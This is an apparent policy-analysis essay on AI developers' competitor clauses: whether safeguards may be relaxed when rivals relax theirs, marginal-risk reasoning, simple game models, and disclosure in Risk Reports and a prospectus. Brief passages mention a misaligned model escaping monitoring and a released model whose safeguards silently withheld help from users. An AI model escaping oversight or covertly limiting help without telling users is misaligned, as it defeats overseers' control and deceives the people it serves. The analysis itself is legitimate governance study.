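| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic uses a doubling of the rate of progress as one test of this acceleration. The promises to delay begin only once a model is highly capable.

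The table doesn't cover a race with a careless competitor. If Anthropic and a rival are level, and the rival can't show that its model is safe, Anthropic has not promised to delay anything. The promise in the second row requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one careless developer is enough to cancel it. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might also pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and the current text says that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is weaker than a commitment to pause. The six-week delay in November looks like a decision of this kind.

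Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules also have opposite defaults when the company knows too little about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards as they are if it can't confirm that a rival is careless. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it finds strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead of them, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. Since AI companies know little about one another's safeguards, OpenAI's default is more protective.

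Other companies have used related ideas. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it sets no conditions for relaxing. In its framework of the same month, Meta set its highest threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's would not uniquely enable it, although the rule does not explicitly mention rivals' models.

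### The argument for following

Anthropic's case for these clauses starts from the fact that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit. The world could end up less safe than if the careful company had carried on.

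A single developer can reduce the total risk, though it can't make it low. If three developers each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and one cuts its share to 0.5, the total falls from 6 points to 4.5, even if the other two change nothing.

A rival's conduct weakens the case for a precaution mainly when the rival's system makes that precaution pointless. Suppose a rival's model will tell anyone who asks how to make a certain poison. A would-be poisoner whom ChatGPT refuses can go to the rival, so the refusal protects few people. This reasoning does not apply to accidents with a developer's own model. OpenAI's framework treats a malicious user and a misaligned model, one that causes harm on its own, as separate dangers that need separate safeguards. If a rival fails to monitor its models, an escape by OpenAI's model is no less harmful. OpenAI would therefore have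 no safety reason to monitor less, yet neither company limits its clause to misuse.

The claim about a lone pause has more support, at least if the pause is long. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. According to Fudan University's summary of what appears to be Anthropic's proposal, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. A useful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and a way to verify that they had.

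One company's restraint accomplishes less than a joint pause, but that does not mean it makes the world less safe. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint still achieved about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. The argument supports relaxing only if holding back does harm. It could do harm if the careful company would otherwise have stayed in front and used its lead well, and if the company that overtook it was much more dangerous. Amodei believes something like this about countries. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

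How long the company holds back also matters. If its nearest careless rival is four months behind, the company would still be in the lead after a delay of six weeks, but not after a delay of a year. Anthropic accepts this in the first row of its table, where it promises to wait only while it has a significant lead. The argument therefore supports limiting a pause more than dropping the promise to pause. For example, a company could promise to delay for up to three months whatever its rivals did, and make only a longer delay conditional.

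A short pause is also less certain to cause a loss of research. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company is moving dozens of employees from teams that develop new models to cybersecurity, monitoring and stronger safeguards during the November delay. A pause can therefore increase safety work at first. After a year or two it could reduce that work, because a company with outdated models would have less revenue to pay researchers and could no longer study the most capable systems directly.

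Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if a company can raise other companies' standards from second place, or from level with the leader, the need for influence is a weaker reason to keep racing. He also thinks the standard Anthropic calls the "top" is far too low, so other companies copying it would not make up for how much Anthropic's racing speeds them up.

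Weakening a safeguard to preserve influence can also undermine that influence. Amodei credits responsible practices with attracting recruits, but those practices can't attract recruits once the company drops them under pressure. Keeping up with rivals preserves Anthropic's influence if it comes mainly from the quality of its models, but following them uses that influence up if it comes from being visibly more careful. Amodei's account supports the second possibility more than his company's policy does.

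The argument for relaxing when rivals do is strongest for a misuse safeguard that a rival has already made useless, or for a long halt that would let a much more dangerous company take the lead. It is weak for short delays and for safeguards against a developer's own accidents. The clauses that allow relaxing are broad enough to cover all four cases.

### Risk in total and at the margin

In the poison example, ChatGPT without its refusal would pose a considerable absolute risk, because it would help a poisoner. Its marginal risk, or what it adds to the risk that rivals' systems already pose, would be small. Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean the argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the risk report, but if this argument plays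 a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it.

Marginal reasoning can be correct about each decision and still produce a bad result over many of them. Suppose developers accept any change that raises the current risk by no more than 4%, because that seems too small to matter. Ten changes of 4% each would raise the risk by about 48% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48), because each increase builds on the earlier ones.

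Two developers could make the ten changes between them by taking turns, with each counting the other's latest relaxation among the risks it can't avoid. Each could honestly report that it had only responded to existing conditions. But the word "unavoidably" is misleading in that case, because each developer's next step depends partly on the other's last one.

A fixed starting point would prevent this drift. If the limit were 4% above the original 100, developers could make only one such change. Both companies already use fixed starting points to measure what their models can do. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. With these dates fixed, a rival's later model can't make a dangerous capability look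 ordinary. Neither company has set such a date for judging how much its own relaxation adds to the overall risk.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is limited. This would let readers notice the climb from 100 to 148 but would not stop it, because the company can acknowledge a high absolute risk and still go ahead by arguing that its own share is small.

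### How a clause changes the game

A competitor clause can also change what developers gain by relaxing. In the example of A and B, suppose the cost of relaxing, h, is 19 for both developers. If B keeps its restriction, A earns 100 by keeping its own and 99 by relaxing. If B relaxes, A earns 92 by keeping its restriction and 86 by relaxing. A therefore earns more by keeping its restriction in both cases, and the same is true of B.

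If both developers have a competitor clause, the penalty for relaxing alone stays at 19, but the penalty for following a rival falls to 10. Employees and journalists have less to complain about if the company only did what its published policy allowed, and the company can point to the rival that moved first.

| | A keeps its restriction | A relaxes, no clause | A relaxes, with a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
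| B keeps its restriction | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| B has relaxed | 92 | 86 | 95 |

Keeping the restriction is still a developer's best choice if its rival keeps its own, but relaxing is now best if the rival relaxes, which makes this an assurance game. A gains 1 by keeping its restriction if B does the same and loses 3 if B relaxes, so A keeps it only if it is more than 75% confident that B will too. Without the clause, A did not need to know anything about B. If both developers lack that confidence, they both relax, each earns 95 instead of 100, and the harm to outsiders rises from 0 to 40. The clause created this danger even though neither developer wanted to relax first.

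From a different starting point, a clause could help. With h at 15 and no clauses, one developer relaxes and the other holds, which causes a harm of 20. Suppose clauses raised the penalty for going first to 19, because a company that relaxed without a rival's example would be breaking its word, and lowered the penalty for following to 10. Depending on what each developer expected of the other, both could then keep their restrictions, with a harm of 0, or both could relax, with a harm of 40. The second row of Anthropic's table could work this way, because it makes weakness more embarrassing when every competitor is careful.

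A clause can also act as a threat. Suppose that only A has one, with the same costs of 19 and 10, and that B's h is 9. If B expects A to keep its restriction, B can earn 109 by relaxing. If B expects A to follow quickly, it can earn only 96, less than its current 100, so it may not relax. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back for a similar reason: each expects the other to race if it speeds up. The clause can therefore deter a company that gains only by relaxing alone. But a rival with an h of 3 earns 102 even after A follows, so the threat does not work on it, and A's clause doubles the harm from 20 to 40.

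OpenAI's clause is probably a weak deterrent because of the conditions that make it safer. OpenAI must spend time confirming what the rival did and must remain more protective than the rival afterwards, so the rival would keep some of the business it had won.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the people it quotes seem to have preferences closer to those in an assurance game. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the laboratories had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. If their employers share that preference, the laboratories need confidence in one another more than permission to relax when rivals do. A clause that makes it easier to follow a rival in relaxing raises the amount of confidence they need.

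### What "comparable" and "more protective" can mean

Both companies' rules require them to compare their safeguards with a rival's. The comparison is easy if both use the same kind of safeguard. A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests is better than one that stops 80%, if both receive the same requests. Different kinds of safeguards are harder to compare, and OpenAI's framework lists several ways to stop a malicious user. A model can refuse to help, a monitoring system can catch the user before the harm becomes too great, or the developer can give access only to people it trusts.

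Consider two developers whose models attract 100 dangerous amateurs and 10 professional teams each. The first uses a filter that stops 90 of the amateurs but only 2 of the teams, who know how to get around it. The second checks its customers' identities, which stops 60 amateurs and 8 teams. The filter lets through 18 attackers and the identity checks let through 42, so the filter is more protective if all attackers are equally dangerous. If a professional team is ten times as likely as an amateur to cause a disaster, the identity checks are more protective. The filter leaves a risk equivalent to 90 amateurs (10 amateurs plus 8 teams counted ten times each), while the identity checks leave a risk equivalent to 60 (40 amateurs plus 2 teams counted ten times each). Which safeguard is more protective depends on how dangerous each kind of attacker is, and the developers may disagree about that.

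A developer that wants to relax can choose whichever estimate of its rivals' risk suits it. OpenAI's framework uses the risk of severe harm as a common unit but doesn't explain how to calculate it for another developer's model. The LessWrong critique found it very unclear what level of assurance OpenAI would accept even for its own safeguards against misuse. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors' "overall risk reduction posture", as far as it can tell, which avoids comparing safeguards one by one but leaves the comparison almost entirely to judgment.

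Even the models' capabilities are hard to compare. OpenAI has suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI wants the first limit to focus on how well developers can monitor a model. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well developers can monitor them.

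Rivals can also misread a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described Anthropic's November decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas HuffPost Greece explained that it concerned pretraining. A competitor that believed the first account would expect an immediate chance to win customers, while one that believed the second would expect an opening only months later. A company that wanted to match Anthropic's restraint would also need to know which kind of pause to match.

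Even if everyone could agree on a score for protection from 0 to 100, OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer would preserve only its rank, not its level of protection. If OpenAI scored 80 and a careless rival scored 20, OpenAI could fall to 21 and remain ahead. If the rival then fell to 5, OpenAI could fall to 6.

The requirement restrains two companies if both observe it. If one is at 80 and the other at 60, the first could relax to 61, but the second could not relax in response, because it would still be the less protective of the two. The restraint fails when a third company has no such rule, because the other two can compare themselves with that company and relax as it does. How far they can relax then depends on the developer that has promised the least.

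Only the condition on overall risk could hold OpenAI to a particular level of safety, and that depends on what the company considers a meaningful increase and the baseline it measures from. Anthropic's second scenario sets a firmer limit, because the competitors it promises to match must be able to argue that catastrophic risk is contained. But that promise applies only when no relevant competitor is careless, which is when a developer has the least reason to relax.

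## What counts as competitive influence on a safety decision

Competitors influenced a developer's safety decision if the developer, given the same technical evidence, would have chosen a different timing, threshold or scope had they behaved differently. The influence is the difference between the two decisions. A competitor clause shows that rivals may influence the developer's future decisions, but it doesn't show whether they influenced the one it has just made.

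Timing means when a developer releases a model and how long it tests the model first. A threshold is the level of danger at which a safeguard applies, and scope is the range of models, users and requests the safeguard covers. Suppose a company's tests show that its model can help with some cyberattacks, and the company sells the model to anyone while a rival's model is also on open sale. If the company would have sold its model only to vetted customers without that competition, the rival changed the scope.

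### Choosing the comparison

Lawyers call this a but-for test. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, describes how the U.S. Supreme Court used one in 2020 to hold that firing a man for being gay is sex discrimination. The Court imagined a woman in the worker's place who was also attracted to men. The employer would presumably have kept her, so the Court concluded that the employer had fired the man because of his sex. Krishnamurthi objects that this comparison changes the worker's sexual orientation as well as his sex, because the imagined woman is heterosexual. The employer might well have fired a gay woman too. The result depends on the comparison, so choosing one requires a principled reason.

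The same problem arises with AI developers. If developer B had not released its model, developer A would also have lacked any evidence about risk that B's release provided. To hold the evidence fixed, we have to imagine that A got it from somewhere else, such as a university's tests.

We also have to decide what B does differently in the comparison. In the earlier example, if h (the cost of relaxing) is 11, A relaxes whatever B does, so B's choice doesn't affect A's. But if A had the whole market to itself, it would gain only the 10 of new demand by relaxing and would lose 11, so it would keep the restriction. Competition therefore changed A's decision. Askell and colleagues make this second comparison when they argue that competition can lead companies to invest less in responsible development than they would without it. A full answer needs both comparisons, one with a rival that keeps its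 restriction and one with no rival.

### Many people and mixed reasons

A rival's conduct can change a decision without being the main reason for it. *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, a law review article, notes that a but-for cause need not be the only or even the main motive, and that one event can have several such causes.

Suppose a committee votes three to two to release a model, and one of the three would have voted no if a rival had not announced a similar model. The announcement changed the result, even though the other four members ignored it. If the vote had been four to one and the announcement had swayed one of the four, the committee would still have released the model without it. If the announcement had swayed two of the four, it would have changed the result, yet each of those two could truthfully say that the release would have gone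 ahead without their vote.

Members may also be wrong about their own reasons. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on medicine, cites research suggesting that an interest can influence people without their knowing it. It adds that outsiders usually can't determine motives reliably, and that the motives behind institutional decisions are "even more opaque". Fernández Domingos and Han could estimate how an opponent's move affected players because hundreds of people made repeated choices, but a company makes a particular decision only once.

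Competition can also shape the technical evidence before anyone meets to decide. If a company cuts its testing from eight weeks to two because a rival is close, the committee sees two weeks of clean results and might approve the release whatever the rival did. The same question therefore applies to the length of the tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition may affect evaluation, access, safety margins and the timing of deployment, but cautions that researchers need to establish such effects in each setting.

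A company could make the question easier to answer by asking it before the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers record what they understand about a decision and what they don't. Their sample questions include how the decision would differ if it were framed another way, and what a rival would gain or lose by deploying without further controls. Written answers would give investigators a dated record. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tested whether the questions work in practice.

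### Influences that resemble competition

A company with no rivals would still want to sell more. If a company loosens a filter to win customers who had never bought an AI model, and would have done so even without rivals, it is seeking revenue rather than responding to competition.

Investors and governments can press a developer to relax its safety constraints for their own reasons, but they can also pass on pressure from rivals. An investor who wants the developer's growth to match a rival's is passing on competitive pressure, while one who wants 30% growth regardless of what rivals do is not. A government's threat to switch suppliers also relies on competition, because it works only if another supplier is available.

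Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause shows how competitive reasons can mix with others. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. But Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and the change came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum over the company's other restrictions. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, wrote that it was not clear whether the two were related. Kaplan's remark is "stated" evidence that rivals mattered, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept the promise if its rivals had behaved differently and nothing else had changed.

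A developer can also learn a better safeguard from a rival. This is not competitive influence if the developer would have adopted the method just as readily from a university's paper. But competition has raised its standard if it adopts the method because staff or customers have noticed that the rival is safer. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard. That promise would not apply to a university's invention, so a safeguard the company adopted only because of the promise would count as competitive influence, though of a welcome kind.

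A rival's release can also provide evidence about risk. If researchers study how people use B's model and find that a feared misuse is harder than they thought, A learns something about its own similar model. Marginal-risk reasoning is different because A's model is as dangerous as before, and A relies on the harm that B's model will do anyway. A decision that depends on this reasoning is subject to competitive influence even if A has no money at stake.

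### How it differs from a conflict of interest

Medicine and finance avoid much of the difficulty because they define a conflict of interest by a person's situation. The National Academies chapter defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not the money influences anyone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's staff bulletin *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022) similarly defines it as an interest that "might incline" an adviser, consciously or not, to give advice that isn't disinterested.

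Neither definition requires knowing what anyone was thinking, and a doctor can disclose a conflict of interest without admitting to bad treatment. But the SEC's staff say that all financial firms have at least some conflicts, and every frontier developer with paying customers and rivals has one too. A general statement that a developer faces competition would be true of every decision it made, so readers would learn almost nothing about any particular decision.

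A conflict of interest also depends on agreement about which interest should come first. A doctor's duty to the patient outranks a drug company's fee, but people disagree about how a developer should weigh profit against safety. Competitive influence can be identified without settling that disagreement, because it includes influence that is reasonable or even beneficial. A useful disclosure could combine the two ideas by giving the circumstances of a particular decision, such as the revenue at stake, and what the developer says it would have done without competitive pressure.

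### Four test cases

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 20 March, but moves the launch to 10 March after learning that a rival will launch on 12 March. Competition changed the launch date. Whether it changed a safety decision depends on what the developer gave up. If its tests ended on 1 March, it lost only launch preparation time, but if they were due to end on 15 March, it lost five days of testing. The launch dates alone would be only "inferred" evidence, like the one-week gap between the releases of an Anthropic model and GPT-5.5, which Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted.

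When a developer loosens a filter after customers leave, a rival influenced the decision if the customers moved to one that allows the blocked requests and the developer would otherwise have kept the filter. If the customers gave up on AI instead, the developer was responding to lost revenue that a monopolist would also have lost. A partly similar case occurred in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that limited its help with building frontier models without telling the user. Researchers objected, and Anthropic quickly made the safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong trade-off", as Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* recounts. Anthropic may have feared losing those researchers to a rival, but it cited no rival's conduct, and the change was to the safeguards' visibility, not their strictness.

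A developer that raises a danger threshold after a rival's model crossed it without incident may have learned something, but probably not much. Suppose it thinks that such a model has either a 10% or a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and considers the two equally likely. Six months without a disaster would happen about 95% of the time if the risk is 10%, and 99.5% of the time if it is 1%. The developer should now think the lower risk is about 51% likely, up from 50%. If it raises its threshold a long way on that evidence, something else probably influenced the decision, and the rival's sales are an obvious possibility. A developer can also redefine a threshold on technical grounds without pointing to a rival. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating an early level of autonomous ability as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought that level required them.

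In the last case, a developer had planned to drop a restriction but keeps it after a rival's lapse causes a scandal. The rival's conduct changed the decision, and competition made the product safer. If the scandal also revealed a danger that the developer had underestimated, part of its caution is a response to evidence. The rest may come from fear of similar publicity, which raises h. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to spend considerably on safety for many types of accident, but argues that frontier companies neglect research into catastrophic ones. It adds that safety spending is hard to separate from improvements in product quality, which also complicates the case of the loosened filter. A rule that required disclosure only when developers relaxed a restriction would miss this case, because the restriction stays the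 same, and would make competition look more harmful than it is.

### A specimen disclosure

This example shows what a developer might publish about loosening a filter that blocked a nurse's question about overdoses. It uses the earlier numbers, and the companies and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| The change | On 4 May, A loosened its filter for questions about poisons and overdoses. The old filter blocked 1,000 requests a day, 990 of them harmless. The new one lets through 900 of the harmless requests and 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. |
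| Rival conduct relied on, and the evidence | B loosened a comparable filter on 2 March. A put the same 500 questions to B's model in February and in March, and the model refused 410 and then 120. Of the 20 hospitals that left A in March and April, 14 named B's looser filter as a reason. A does not know how closely B monitors accounts. If B had kept its filter, A would have kept its own until July. |
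| Revenue or time at stake | A has lost $6 million a year, and contracts worth another $15 million a year come up for renewal by July. A better filter, which would catch all 10 dangerous requests, needs two more months. |
| Options rejected | Keeping the old filter until July. Loosening it only for verified hospitals, which would have taken three weeks and kept about $12 million of the $15 million. |
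| Expected change in absolute risk | A estimates that the yearly chance of its model contributing to a fatal poisoning rises from 1% to 3%. A has not subtracted poisonings that B's model might have caused anyway. |
| Who approved and who dissented | The safety committee approved the change by three votes to two. The heads of safeguards and medical policy dissented and preferred the hospital-only version. |
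| What would reverse it | A will restore the old filter within two days if audits find more than 5 dangerous requests a day getting through, and within a week if B restores its own. A will install the better filter by 4 July in any case. |

A capability report describes what a model can do, and a list of tests shows what the developer checked. Both could be identical before and after 4 May because the model itself did not change. An outsider can learn from the first field that the model's protection changed, and by how much.

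Outsiders can check the evidence about B by putting similar questions to its model, and B can reply that it now catches dangerous users by monitoring their accounts. Readers can also see that six of the 20 hospitals did not name B's filter, so A might have lost some customers anyway. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to compare its safeguards with competitors' only if the company judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument. A's decision to keep its hospital customers might not meet either condition.

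The revenue figure shows how strong the temptation was, and it is most useful when compared with the options A rejected. The hospital-only version would have kept $12 million of the $15 million a year, so loosening the filter for everyone protected about $3 million more and let A act three weeks sooner. Testing the model could not reveal that A had a narrower alternative.

The risk field gives the expected effect of answering 2 more dangerous requests a day, or about 730 a year. A capability report might state that the model can explain how to poison someone, which was equally true under the old filter. A's estimate could easily be wrong, but critics can challenge a rise from 1% to 3% more usefully than a statement that the risk remains acceptable. A also didn't subtract the harm B might do, so B's carelessness can't make A's own increase look small.

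The vote shows who is responsible and that people with the same evidence disagreed. If both dissenters worked on safety and all three supporters ran commercial teams, readers would have more reason to suspect that the decision was based on revenue. Public dissent can be awkward for employees, so the specimen gives job titles instead of names, though in a small company titles would do very little to hide who they are. Under Anthropic's policy, internal feedback on a Risk Report goes to the company's leadership, board and trust, but the policy does not list dissents among a report's required contents.

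The conditions for reversal let outsiders check A's explanation later. A claims that it would have kept its filter until July if B had kept its own. If B restores its filter in June and A does not follow within a week, A will have broken a promise, and readers will have good reason to doubt that A loosened its filter because B dropped its own.

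## What developers disclose about competition now

The specimen disclosure goes well beyond what developers have promised to publish. Developers now disclose information about competition in safety reports, share prospectuses and documents that AI laws require, most of which serve another purpose. Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring a developer to explain how rivals affected a decision, but it covers arguments about risk and leaves out the fear of losing customers.

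### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under the policy it put into force in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the catastrophic risks its models pose, the safeguards against them, and any noteworthy changes to those safeguards since the previous report, including temporary ones. Anthropic must also explain there why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

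Anthropic's report must include additional information if the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is relatively small. The report must describe what Anthropic knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', now and in the future, and explain how that comparison affected the risk assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping Anthropic's models or building more capable ones, including benefits to the company's mission and safety research, and list the steps Anthropic took to warn the public and encourage regulation.

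The required explanation of how the comparison affected the assessment comes close to disclosing competitive influence, but it concerns risk rather than money. If Anthropic loosened a safeguard because customers were leaving for a rival, and judged the added risk acceptable without considering rivals' models, it would not have made a marginal-risk argument and would not have to provide any of the four extra items. It would have to provide all four if it justified a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model, even if it had never lost a customer. None of the items covers the revenue at stake or what Anthropic would have done if its rivals had been more careful.

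The extra items are required when the marginal-risk argument plays any part in a decision, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only when the argument plays a "major role". The policy doesn't say how to tell a major role from a minor one. The officer responsible for the policy makes the judgment calls about what it means, and that officer and the chief executive approve the report themselves when the role is minor. They therefore have some influence over whether the report needs anyone else's approval.

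Approval by the board and the trust could be a check on competitive pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and states that they generally choose a majority of the directors. People with no stake in the company's revenue have less reason to approve a risk to protect that revenue. But Zvi Mowshowitz, analyzing the filing on his blog thezvi, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

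The public may not learn about a change until long after it happens. Anthropic can publish a report up to 30 days after the date it covers, and the next report up to six months later. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard the day after the date the first report covers, readers might not find out for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes analyses of some new models between reports, but weakening a safeguard on an existing model does not trigger one.

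Anthropic may also remove trade secrets and other confidential business information from the public version. A comparison with competitors could easily contain both, especially if it covers Anthropic's unreleased models. Since July, the company has had to disclose the existence of each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so some people outside the leadership would know what the public version omitted.

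Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, but it is unclear whether any report has yet relied on the marginal-risk provision. In the July policy, Anthropic described the danger of one developer pausing for safety while others without strong protections continued. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which makes it less likely that the earlier reports relied heavily on the marginal-risk argument. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training while Anthropic continued, though Anthropic maintained that its safeguards were adequate.

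Anthropic's clearest disclosure about competition so far is in the policy. In the introduction, Anthropic explains that it rewrote the policy in February, removing the promise to pause, because one company's restraint may not reduce the overall risk. Its own disclosure rules did not require it to give this reason. When it changes the policy, Anthropic promises only to publish the new version by the day it takes effect and to record how it differs from the old one. The board approves changes after consulting the trust.

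When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, but the rewrite also weakened its commitments. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It was also concerned that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company that openly cites competition may therefore make it easier for its rivals to do the same.

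### OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment

In April 2025, OpenAI promised that if it adjusted its safety requirements because a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it would "first" confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The word "first" suggests that the public would hear about weaker requirements before they took effect.

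OpenAI might meet its promise to acknowledge an adjustment with one sentence saying that it had changed its cybersecurity requirements in response to another developer. The announcement doesn't commit it to naming the rival, giving the revenue at stake or reporting internal disagreement. In the framework, OpenAI separately promises to share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. That would tell readers more, but mostly about the safeguards rather than the reasons for changing them.

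It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever made such an adjustment. OpenAI can also take rivals' weak safeguards into account in an ordinary review without having to acknowledge it, so rivals could have influenced its requirements even if it has never announced an adjustment.

OpenAI also promised to keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier model release. It prepares one report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and another on how its safeguards work and were checked. If OpenAI published the details, an outsider who compared the safeguards reports for two successive models might notice that a filter had weakened. But OpenAI need not explain in the reports whether it weakened the filter because of new evidence, customer complaints or a rival's product.

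OpenAI has revealed more about competition when it had no duty to. Altman announced earlier releases after DeepSeek's R1, and the company complained about the competitive disadvantage of its second training pause, in September 2026. In the framework, OpenAI promises to acknowledge a change to its safety requirements only if it makes the change because of a less careful rival. That promise covers neither statement, because Altman was announcing a change to release dates and a pause makes safeguards stricter.

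### What Anthropic told investors

Before a US company can sell shares to the public, it must file a prospectus that describes its business and the main risks to investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

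Several of the warnings describe the position of developer A, which keeps a restriction that its rival has dropped. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes a warning that Anthropic's precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt similar limits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that the wider industry may not adopt similar measures, leaving risks that Anthropic can't fully reduce by itself. Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models didn't cause it.

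The prospectus also presents openness as a competitive disadvantage. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic's warning that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors", and could do so again. Anthropic adds that the regulation it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors. If both warnings are accurate, disclosing more than its rivals can hurt a company even when the disclosures contain nothing embarrassing.

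Some of the figures show why a delay could be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, so a developer that skipped a release could soon be selling an outdated product. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and must pay whether or not its sales grow. Two customers account for about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If they are about the same size, losing either would cut Anthropic's revenue by more than the 8% that A lost in the earlier example.

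However, Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures in thezvi. It could probably afford a delay of a few weeks, but a year's delay might put it in difficulty if customers left while it still had to pay for computing power.

These warnings describe how safety could hurt Anthropic's business. They don't identify any safeguards that Anthropic weakened, or tests that it shortened, because of a rival. A prospectus can leave out such a decision and still cover everything that matters to shareholders, even if the decision matters a great deal to other people. Suppose Anthropic had made the decision in the specimen disclosure, which tripled the estimated yearly chance that the model would contribute to a fatal poisoning. The contracts at stake were worth $15 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion,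 or about $67 billion a year at that pace, so the contracts would be about 0.02% of its sales, too little for most investors to care about.

### Whether the warnings mean anything

Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies about to sell shares commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A long list can protect a company from investors who later claim it misled them.

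Lansing gives the filing more weight than Anthropic's other publications because the company is legally bound to tell the truth in it. That is a fair reason to trust its statements of fact more than those in a blog post, but a warning in the filing is still not a commitment. Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow it down, and it could drop those measures the next day without contradicting the warning. The filing's cover also states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

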